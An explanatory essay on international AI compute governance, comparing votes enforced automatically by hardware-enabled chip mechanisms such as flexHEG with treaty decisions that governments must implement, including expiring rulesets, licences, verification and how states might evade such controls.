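# Votes That AI Chips Enforce Automatically and Treaty Decisions That States Must Carry Out

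## What is the difference between a vote that chips enforce and one that governments carry out?

International organisations make decisions by vote or consensus, and national governments then carry them out. A decision may bind a government that voted against it, but nothing changes on that government's territory until its own ministries, courts and inspectors act. AI governance researchers have proposed a different arrangement, in which a group of states would vote on rules for the computer chips used for advanced AI. The states in favour would sign the new rules cryptographically, and the chips would then apply them in every member state, including those that voted no.

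A *self-executing vote* is a collective decision that takes effect on chips once enough parties have signed it, without any action by the states that opposed it. A *compliance-dependent decision* takes effect only to the extent that each state carries it out. Nearly all treaty decisions are of this second kind.

### AI chips and the case for common rules

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic used in AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

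*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, and 10,000 of them a little over a day. Large training runs therefore happen in data centres with thousands of chips, so a limit on the size of a run is in practice a limit on what people may do with large collections of chips.

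Some governments have already written rules in these units. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

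States have reason to want common rules, because a state that restrains its own developers is immediately worse off and gains little if a rival carries on. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states are reluctant to regulate heavily without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same. Suspicion makes this worse, because a state that merely fears its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat first.

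Chips are a convenient place to apply a shared rule because, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, each chip is a physical object with one location and one owner at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need not affect ordinary computing. Few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

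A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature built into or around an AI chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. One would report the chip's rough location, and another would add up the computation that went into a model. O'Gara and colleagues also describe offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence.

### How a chip can refuse an update

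A digital signature would connect a vote to a chip. A signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a file to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. Changing even one character makes the check fail. A signature also serves as evidence to outsiders, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation, so a state that signed a new rule could not easily deny it later.

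Many devices already use signatures this way. The manufacturer stores its public key in the device, and the device rejects any firmware (the low-level software that controls hardware) without a matching signature. A device can also require several signers. Under a *k-of-n rule*, an update is valid when at least *k* of *n* votes or signatures support it. The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates that engineers began in 2009, uses this kind of rule. Software that follows it accepts a file only when a set number of different keys have signed it, and two signatures from the same key count as one. An attacker who steals fewer than that number of keys cannot push out a false update.

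Chip governance would give governments the role that software companies now have. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *FlexHEG*, in which a small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and controls what goes in and out. The processor would hold a *ruleset*, the machine-readable rules that the chip enforces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that the processor accept a new ruleset only if all the participating states, or some large fraction of them, have signed it. Each ruleset would expire after a set period so that a chip's owner could not keep using the old one.

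The signature check covers only who signed and whether the file is intact, not whether the decision was lawful, sensible, or made under threat. Any protection against a bad decision has to come from elsewhere, such as the number of signatures the chip requires or limits written into the hardware beforehand.

### How an ordinary treaty decision takes effect

A treaty body also starts with a proposal and a procedure for adopting it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the phase-out schedule for everyone by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Other treaties let members opt out of decisions they oppose. Under the whaling convention of 1946, a member can do this by objecting within a fixed period, as Norway did to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling.

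After a treaty decision is adopted, each state has to implement it. The decision binds the state, but companies make the refrigerants or train the AI models. A legislature therefore has to pass a law, or a ministry has to change a licence, and then somebody has to inspect the companies and punish those that break the rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how much work this step would involve for AI. Each party promises to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, to conduct none itself, and to permit none within its jurisdiction. A central technical body may change that threshold, subject to a veto by the leading states, but each government still has to impose and enforce the ban in its own country.

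Reporting gives the other members something to check. In the same draft, a party must declare every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it starts and hand over the training code for review. If a party discovers a forbidden run on its own territory, it must report the run and stop it. Because parties may not report honestly, the draft also provides for inspectors, satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers.

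If the reports look wrong, the other members can ask for an explanation, then open a formal dispute, and finally retaliate, for example by imposing sanctions or suspending the offender's benefits under the treaty. Retaliation also hurts the states that impose it, so they have to decide whether the breach is serious enough to justify it. A state that expects no retaliation has a good deal of freedom to depart from the decision.

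### Three terms that sound alike

Lawyers have long used "self-executing" in a different sense, to describe a treaty that national courts can apply directly, without a statute to implement it. Dutch courts can apply suitable treaty provisions this way, but in Britain a treaty changes domestic law only through an Act of Parliament.

An international decision can bind a country without being carried out, as the US case of *Medellín v. Texas* shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell dozens of arrested Mexicans about their right to consular help, and it required American courts to review their convictions. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that this judgment bound the country internationally but was not law that US courts could enforce, because Congress had passed no statute making it so. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners,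 later that year. Even a treaty that is self-executing in the legal sense needs a judge to apply it and officials who obey the judge, while a self-executing vote on chips would take effect without them.

"Self-enforcing" comes from game theory. An agreement is *self-enforcing* when each state finds it in its own interest to keep it, with no outside enforcer. Aarne and Petrie do not use the word, but their model of two rival powers captures the idea. Set the value of keeping an AI agreement at 1. If one side breaks it, a race follows, which ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both with probability $p$. Otherwise the side that cheated first wins with probability $q$ and gets a prize worth $W$, and losing is worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

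$$W \times (1-p) \times q < 1.$$

With a prize worth 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds if the first cheater's chance of winning is below about 74%. With a prize worth 2, that threshold falls to about 56%. These inputs are guesses, and in the model, defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe, so the results may understate the appeal of cheating.

Whether an agreement is carried out automatically is separate from whether its members have reason to keep it. Countries keep to shared radio frequencies without a machine compelling them, because interference would hurt them too. Chips might apply every vote correctly while one member looks for a way to break the enclosure, because it would be better off outside the agreement. Automatic execution removes a state's choice about whether to implement a decision, but the state may still want to escape it.

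### One vote, two routes

Suppose a body has five members, A to E, with one vote each, and permits training runs of up to $10^{25}$ FLOP. After a worrying incident, A, B and C vote to lower the limit to $10^{24}$, and D and E vote against. Companies in D and E are about to start runs of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which were legal before the vote.

Suppose first that this is an ordinary treaty decision, and that the treaty lets a simple majority bind everyone. D's government says it respects the result and will bring a bill to parliament next year, but its company will have finished by then. E's government adopts the new limit at once but rules that the long first phase of training and the later refinement are separate runs, each with its own allowance. (Scher and colleagues guard against this by defining a training run broadly and setting a separate, lower limit for training after the first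 phase.) Either government could also do nothing and hope that nobody notices. The legal limit is now $10^{24}$ in all five countries, but in D and E the limit in practice is whatever their governments enforce, until A, B and C find out and decide to press the matter.

Now suppose that the chips enforce the limit under a 3-of-5 rule. A, B and C sign the new ruleset, and the chips in all five countries switch to it. When the companies in D and E submit their runs, the chips limit each run to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Neither government needs to pass a law or instruct anyone. A government that does nothing therefore complies, whereas under a treaty it would fail to comply. To get out, it has to act, such as by tampering with chips or building new ones without the mechanism.

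The example is simpler than the proposals. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over rule changes, and the council in Scher and colleagues' draft, which begins with only the United States and China, acts by consensus. If D or E held a veto, the vote would fail on either route, so a 3-to-2 result can bind only states that have accepted that they might lose.

No international body now holds such power over chips. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties would need most are also the least mature, and cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. Diplomacy is further behind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two months later their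 presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Each government will interpret and apply these understandings for itself.

The comparison between the two routes therefore concerns a proposal, and it raises questions that the designs alone cannot settle:

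- What would still depend on governments, even if the chips worked perfectly?
- What do D and E lose when they can no longer delay, reinterpret or quietly ignore a decision, and do the winners lose anything as well?
- How much more is a vote worth when nobody can evade the result, and how large should the majority be?
- Would negotiators bargain harder, and how would a government explain a defeat at home if it could do nothing to soften it?
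- When international organisations have tried to make penalties automatic, did the penalties actually follow?
- If the new limit turned out to be a mistake, who could reverse it, and how fast?
- Would states like D and E join such a body in the first place?

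## How would a signed vote change what chips do?

The vote by A, B and C produces a signed file, but the chips that have to apply it are in data centres in D and E, whose owners would rather not load it. Whether the owners can refuse depends on how the chips handle updates. The most detailed public account is an appendix by Aarne and Petrie on how a group of states could change the ruleset on flexHEG devices. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes the signature check.

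### From signatures to a new limit

The procedure starts during assembly, when the manufacturer stores each approver's public key in the guarantee processor. An *approver* is a state or bloc whose signature is required for every change to the ruleset. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major powers, though smaller countries might share one signature as a bloc.

When the approvers want a new rule, engineers write it into an update file, which also specifies how long the update is valid. Each approver that agrees signs the file with its private key. The file can then reach the chips by any route, including a storage drive that someone carries into a data centre with no internet connection.

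The guarantee processor then counts the valid signatures from different signers on its list and accepts the update once the count reaches *k*.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, *k* equals *n*, so every approver has a veto. The most risk-tolerant approver therefore in effect decides how strict the rules can be. A country that is not an approver has no vote, but its chips still apply the result. The 3-of-5 rule in the example is closer to an alternative that Aarne and Petrie discuss, in which some states might have more votes than others.

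The number of signatures required could also depend on the kind of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within an agreed range, which might suit a training limit. An update could also change the list of signers. Unless such changes needed more than three signatures, A, B and C could remove D and E from the list.

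A new limit also has to work on a chip that performs only a small part of a training run. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, each guarantee processor logs the number of operations performed by its own chip and by every other chip whose results have reached it. Chips send their logs along with their data, and the receiver keeps the highest figure for each chip so it doesn't count the same work twice. When the total reaches the limit, the processor halts the run.

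A developer might get round the compute limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were fresh data. To prevent this, the device could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected the data or, some months earlier, had recorded a hash of it (a short code computed from its contents). With a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a three-month wait, reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP in ten instalments would take more than two years.

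### Why the rules have to expire

So far, nothing forces D's company to install the file. The company controls every cable that leads to its chips, so it can ignore the update, and it could also block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that a time limit is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chip has to stop by default and run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission.

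Aarne and Petrie's expiring rulesets apply this idea. A clock inside the device counts down the *update lifetime*, the period for which a signed ruleset stays valid. Their example is three months, although they suggest about one month for the earliest versions so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. If the owner has not installed a newer update by the end, the device locks or falls back to a stricter baseline ruleset. D's company can still refuse the new limit, but it then loses the normal use of its chips. This is what makes the vote self-executing. (Rules that only became looser would not need an expiry date, because owners would want to install them.)

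However, the vote does not take effect immediately. Suppose the current ruleset expires on 1 April, and A, B and C sign the lower limit on 1 February. D's company can keep using the old ruleset for two more months. With 10,000 H100s at peak speed, its planned run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would take about six days, or less than three weeks at a third of that speed. The company could finish the run that A, B and C wanted to prevent. The example assumed that chips in all five countries switch promptly, but this happens only if the ruleset's lifetime is very short or the owners cooperate.

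Petrie and Aarne describe another arrangement that could shorten the delay. Each chip would regularly need a new licence to keep operating, and each licence would specify the oldest ruleset version that the chip may run. If licences lasted a week, D's company could put off the new limit for a week at most, however long the ruleset itself was valid. Operators would have more work, especially at sites that keep their chips off the internet for security. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, could bring licences into those sites without letting data out.

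An owner might also install the new ruleset, prove to the other states that it did, and then reload the old one. Rollback protection prevents this by having the device store a version number in secure memory and reject any ruleset with a lower number.

But if no state can return to the old rules after updating, the last to update has an advantage. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could quietly delay installation until the others had updated, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Even A, which voted for the lower limit, has some reason to let D install it first. Expiry limits how long this advantage lasts but doesn't remove it.

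### When the approvers cannot agree

Every chip locks if the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset before the current one expires, whereas a stalemate in an ordinary treaty body usually leaves the old rules in force. An approver can therefore threaten not to sign the next update until the others give it something, even something unrelated to AI.

A state that carries out its threat to withhold its signature also hurts itself, because its own chips lock too. A state with a small AI industry loses less than one whose economy depends on AI, so it can probably hold out longer. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism. Such a state could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

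Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current ruleset. New rules would still need every signature, but keeping the old ones would not. A single holdout could then block a change without shutting anything down. (Under the 3-of-5 rule this procedure adds little, since any three states could sign the old rules again as a new update.)

A state could also abuse extensions. Suppose all five states are approvers and sign a stricter ruleset, and D then secretly signs an extension of the old one for a few of its data centres. If one signature is enough, the chips there keep running under the old limit and cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

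Requiring more signatures makes this kind of cheating harder, but it also makes a shutdown easier to threaten. If an extension needs $m$ signatures out of $n$, then $m$ approvers acting together can secretly keep the old rules alive. A shutdown requires enough refusals to leave fewer than $m$ willing signers, which means

$$n - m + 1$$

approvers. The two group sizes always add up to $n + 1$, so no choice of $m$ makes both kinds of abuse harder. With five approvers and $m = 1$, one state can cheat, but all five would have to refuse before the chips locked. With $m = 4$, cheating takes four states, while any two can cause a shutdown. A simple majority sets both numbers at three. If there are only three approvers, as Aarne and Petrie note, a majority rule lets two of them hold the system hostage and make demands of the third.

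Aarne and Petrie also suggest some technical protections. Chips could prove remotely which version they were running, although a government might claim that some had been lost in transit and so could not report. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

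Another option is to accept the threat of a shutdown. If every approver had to renew its consent every few months, AI development could continue only while all the major powers were content with it. Some people would consider this requirement reasonable, since the technology might endanger everyone. It would be easier to accept if it covered only the chips used for research and development, so that a failed negotiation did not also shut down critical systems that rely on AI.

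### Updates every ten minutes

A longer lifetime gives the losing side more time to finish what it was doing, but a shorter one turns a disagreement into an emergency sooner. The most extreme proposal comes from David Dalrymple, also known as davidad, who developed the original flexHEG concept. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) proposed that the authorities should be able to update policies "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that the chips could also help in an emergency response to an AI catastrophe.

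A one-way broadcast would carry the new rules to the chips. Dalrymple would require the policies to be largely public, so that no authority could secretly shut down a company's operations. The signers could also change the quorum itself by a quorum vote, and could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

If chips had to apply new rules within ten minutes, D's company would complete only about 0.1% of its planned run before the lower limit took effect. But a government could not consult its own experts in ten minutes, let alone its parliament. States would have to make most of the decision in advance, for example by authorising a duty officer to sign or by agreeing on test results that would trigger a halt. D and E could argue about those arrangements beforehand but would have little chance to discuss the particular case.

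Even if chips allowed the rules to change every ten minutes, states could keep renewing the same ruleset and save rapid changes for emergencies. But if permission lasted only ten minutes, a broken connection could stop a data centre almost at once. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore communications or deliver a new licence by hand. Different thresholds for different updates might offer a compromise, with a quick procedure for a short halt and a slower one for lasting rules.

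### General rules, individual licences and verification

The procedure described so far is for a *ruleset-based agreement*, in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. A vote changes the rules for every chip at once, so it is fairly hard to single out one country. A majority could still do so by restricting a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses.

An *operating licence* is much more selective. It permits a particular device to run, or to perform a particular action, for a limited time. States could withhold licences from a company that had broken a rule in a way its chips could not detect, or from chips that a government claimed to have lost. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences that carry a computing budget. Once a chip uses up its budget, the owner must apply for more, and the authorities can refuse if they think the risks have grown.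 They could pause AI development this way without writing a new rule.

Whether a chip stops also depends on how many governments must sign its licence. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when every government in the group refuses to license it. If all of them must sign, any one government can stop a foreign company's chips by doing nothing.

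In a *verification-based agreement*, chips produce proof of what they did, and states themselves respond to violations. After a vote for the lower limit, D's company could still carry out its run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but it could not then prove that it had kept to $10^{24}$. A, B and C would have to decide how to respond. Owners could install updates voluntarily, because each proof would show which ruleset it referred to. The vote would remain a compliance-dependent decision, but the other states would have much better evidence of who was complying.

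| | General ruleset | Operating licences | Verification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a vote changes | The rules on every chip | Whether particular chips may run | What each state is expected to prove |
| If D's company ignores the vote | Its chips lock or fall back when the old rules expire | Its chips stop when their licences run out | Its chips keep running, but it cannot prove compliance |
| What withholding signatures can do | Lock everyone's chips | Stop selected chips | Nothing to the chips |

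Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option they call a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period on condition that its rivals do the same. Owners cannot be outvoted under this arrangement, but they also cannot withdraw before the period ends.

Petrie and colleagues developed the idea of a voted ruleset in detail, but they doubt that it is the right place to start. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties are still too vague to turn into rules that a chip could check. States might also regard an imposed ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is probably to use the devices for verification, without forced updates but perhaps with binding commitments.

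### How far the hardware has got

Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 roadmap described an effort costing $10 million to $100 million, with large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that building the mechanism into new chips would take longer, with 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until those chips replaced older ones at the frontier of AI development.

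The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round specifically for this technology, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for designs and prototypes of hardware-enabled mechanisms more generally. In April 2026, however, Ansari still classed flexHEG verification and built-in off-switches as technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

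The most detailed new design since mid-2025 is Petrie's embedded off-switch, which relies on licences. It would place thousands of small security blocks throughout an AI chip, and even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence that works only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The licence adds to an allowance that falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

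This design has not been built, and Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work. The public keys would be part of the circuit, so it would be hard to change the signers on chips already in use. FlexHEG's updatable list of signers avoids that problem.

Other researchers have moved away from putting controls on the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws that can be fixed only through a major effort, which might require replacing millions of chips. It suggests using separate hardware built only for verification, which would leave enforcement to governments.

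Treaty proposals mostly rely on familiar methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. Their list of measures does not include a ruleset that states update by vote. The nearest equivalent in Ansari's survey is a system in which several governments must sign before a large training run can begin. Ansari rates it as speculative, reports that no prototype exists, and says one unsolved problem is what the system should do when a government does not respond.

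## What would still depend on governments?

A signed ruleset applies only to chips that contain the mechanism. After A, B and C vote to lower the limit to $10^{24}$ FLOP and the old rules expire, D's company cannot do its planned run on governed chips. It could still use older chips that its government never declared, or new ones built without a guarantee processor. The vote therefore takes effect automatically on only some of the world's AI chips, and how many depends on governments keeping promises that the chips cannot enforce.

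### Getting the chips installed and inspected

Each member state would have to make its companies use governed chips and forbid the alternatives, so the members would need to agree on which chips count as AI chips. Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate that definition continually as technology changes. Signed updates cannot enforce the definition, because they cannot stop a country with its own factories from deciding that a certain kind of chip no longer needs the governance mechanism.

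The members also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each major bloc at every production site and send a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for detailed testing. If a factory slips $n$ compromised devices into its output and testers sample a fraction $s$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If testers checked one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Sampling therefore works better against someone trying to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips, than against someone trying to copy a finished model out of the system, which might take only one.

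No enclosure can be trusted completely against an owner with unlimited access to it, so inspectors would also have to visit data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry that covers governed chips, ungoverned chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories, with random visits to each. Members could do without the registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, if they could block every kind of violation, and if nobody worried about ungoverned chips. Aarne and Petrie think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when states first came to rely on the system.

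A government that lost the vote could obstruct this work by delaying the inspectors' visas, closing a building on national security grounds, or arguing for months about what belongs in the registry.

### Older chips and missing chips

Chips made before the agreement would leave a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. None of them contains a guarantee processor, so each year without an agreement adds more chips that cannot enforce a vote.

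Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of the chips based on manufacturers' records. Engineers could then recall some of the chips and fit the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep records for export controls. But they don't think a census could prove that no secret government data centre exists, and missing even a small share of the chips might matter. If the census missed a thousandth of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, the missing chips would have as much as 23,000 H100s. At peak speed, they could finish D's run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in less than three days.

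Aarne and Petrie reply that the rules only have to govern the frontier. Whoever has the most computing power will generally have the strongest models and can use them to defend against weaker ones, so it should be tolerable if small clusters escape the rules. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards for similar reasons. This argument makes sense for a limit that rises as technology improves. It is less useful to A, B and C, who lowered their limit because they thought runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP were too dangerous for anyone to carry out.

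Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than count on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in, because this work doesn't depend on new technology.

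A government could move governed chips to a secret site and claim they were lost. That claim would be plausible only if chips sometimes go missing, so Aarne and Petrie want to reduce ordinary losses. For example, owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

Self-execution does save governments some work here. In a verification-based agreement, the holder of a missing chip can use it for anything, because the holder can stop providing proof. Under an expiring ruleset, the missing chip still applies the old limit and later locks or falls back to the baseline, unless someone has defeated its protection.

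### Can code bind a state?

Researchers have already debated whether software can enforce agreements between countries, although they had payments in mind rather than chips. In *Fully-automated liberalism*, Reinsberg (2020) proposed using smart contracts for this. A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms without further instructions once the parties have started it. It is stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily alter it.

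Reinsberg imagined a climate agreement in which each state paid a deposit into such a contract. If a state missed its emissions target, the contract would pay its deposit to people who had planted trees. A government could use this arrangement to constrain its successors. If President Obama had staked money on the Paris Agreement, the later US withdrawal would have sent that money to a fund for climate adaptation. Other states would also no longer have to guess whether a breach would be punished. The contract could take effect only once enough states were complying, so that no state had to risk going first.

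*Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) describes two nations on the brink of war that sign a blockchain contract under which an aggressor pays its victim. If Nation A reports an attack and Nation B denies it, someone has to decide who is right and record the answer on the blockchain, because the program can use only information stored there. Both nations must trust that arbitrator, and if the arbitrator is a person or an institution, enforcement is no longer automatic.

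Reinsberg suggested that the facts could come from internet-connected sensors or from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. Lehmann objects that somebody still has to declare what happened before the contracts can pay out. Some markets avoid this by treating their own final price as the truth, but traders can manipulate them, and there is very little evidence that they get the facts right. Sensors might work in principle, but a faulty one could trigger an enormous payment, and whoever ran the sensors would in effect become the arbitrator.

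Lehmann's other main objection is that a program cannot take a penalty from a national treasury. It can pay out only what the parties deposited beforehand, and a serious treaty would probably need deposits of billions of dollars. Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, Iran placed the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money in escrow with a third party.

Reinsberg had already conceded much of this. Full automation works only for events on the blockchain itself. A contract that needs enforcement in the physical world is as ineffective as ordinary international law against a powerful state that breaks its promises, and states might promise less if punishment were certain. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many of the relevant facts software could ever establish.

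A limit on training compute avoids much of Lehmann's criticism. The guarantee processor counts operations inside the device, so no arbitrator has to decide whether a governed chip has reached the limit. Nobody has to pay a deposit either, because the penalty is the loss of the chip's computing power. The amounts at stake are also large enough to matter. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $4 billion, close to the value of Iran's deposit.

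The criticism still applies to anything a chip cannot measure, especially the purpose of a computation. Aarne and Petrie give the example of using a model to find weaknesses in a computer system. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A chip might not even be able to detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. If A, B and C voted to ban AI-assisted cyberattacks, the chips in D and E could not enforce the ban. The members would need investigators to establish what happened and an arbitrator to rule on it, and then states might withhold a licence or impose sanctions.

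A chip also has no record of work done entirely on other machines. The treaty might forbid anyone to exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP, but a governed chip can only block its own part in such a run. Lehmann's point about sensors also applies to the guarantee processor. It sits in a building that its owner controls, so other states can rely on its count only if they trust the manufacturer and the inspectors.

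### Leaving by making new chips

A state could escape future votes by making its own chips without the mechanism. No update can lock those chips, so domestic production is the main way out once a ruleset is in force. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual and to give the other members time to react. No single state now has a complete supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could deliberately keep production divided.

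China is the most important test, because US export controls have given it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4% for 2026, even though it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

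Some of this production depends on foreign parts. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type that Chinese firms can probably supply, and the rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

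Huawei also lags in chip quality. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that the company plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, three years after TSMC's target. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will probably remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total computing power produced.

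Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how many chips the site could run. Blurred fan blades helped show which buildings were operating. They put the site's working capacity in November 2026 at about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

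New production would take months to become a working data centre. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of work on a silicon wafer to a finished Huawei chip, and Cottier and Bye assume another four months from sale to operation. On those assumptions, a country that started with bare wafers would need about nine months, even if its factories were ready. A country that was already making governed chips and stopped fitting the guarantee processor might need only the four months from sale to operation. Inspectors at the factory would probably notice the change. If the government sent them away, that would also alert the other members.

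But even a slow exit may be fast enough to defeat a particular rule. The chips at Horinger are far too few to win a race against the United States, but at a third of their peak speed they could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about ten hours. If A, B and C mainly fear that someone will train one dangerous model, D can make their vote ineffective without catching up with Nvidia.

A government could also prepare to leave an agreement while it was still a member in good standing. It might stockpile components, as Chinese firms did when they built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024. Leaving will probably also get easier over time. In a scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its estimated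 output for 2026.

### When only one side escapes

A state that secretly escapes the rules could do more harm than one that leaves openly, because the other members remain bound. If D had to alter each of its governed chips by hand to free them from the limit, its advantage would grow slowly, but a software flaw might let it free many at once. D could then train whatever it liked while chips in the other countries kept applying the limit, and the more reliably they did so, the further ahead D could get.

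Under the 3-of-5 rule, A, B and C could sign a looser ruleset as soon as they discovered what D had done. If every change needed D's signature, D could refuse, and the others would have to find a way around the rules enforced by their own chips. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many important states.

They therefore suspect that a verification-based agreement would be more stable, although it looks weaker at first. A member can begin a forbidden run whenever it likes. A ruleset would make that harder, but it would also make it harder for the other members to respond. Without one, their chips don't prevent them from starting their own runs as soon as they detect the cheating, so the first cheater gets only a small lead and has less reason to cheat.

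Aarne and Petrie make an exception for violations that could cause a catastrophe or win a permanent advantage within hours. A response would then come too late, so it would be better if the chips blocked the work from the start. They did not find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025. That judgement depends on how much a large data centre can do in a few hours, so states would have to revisit it as AI systems improve.

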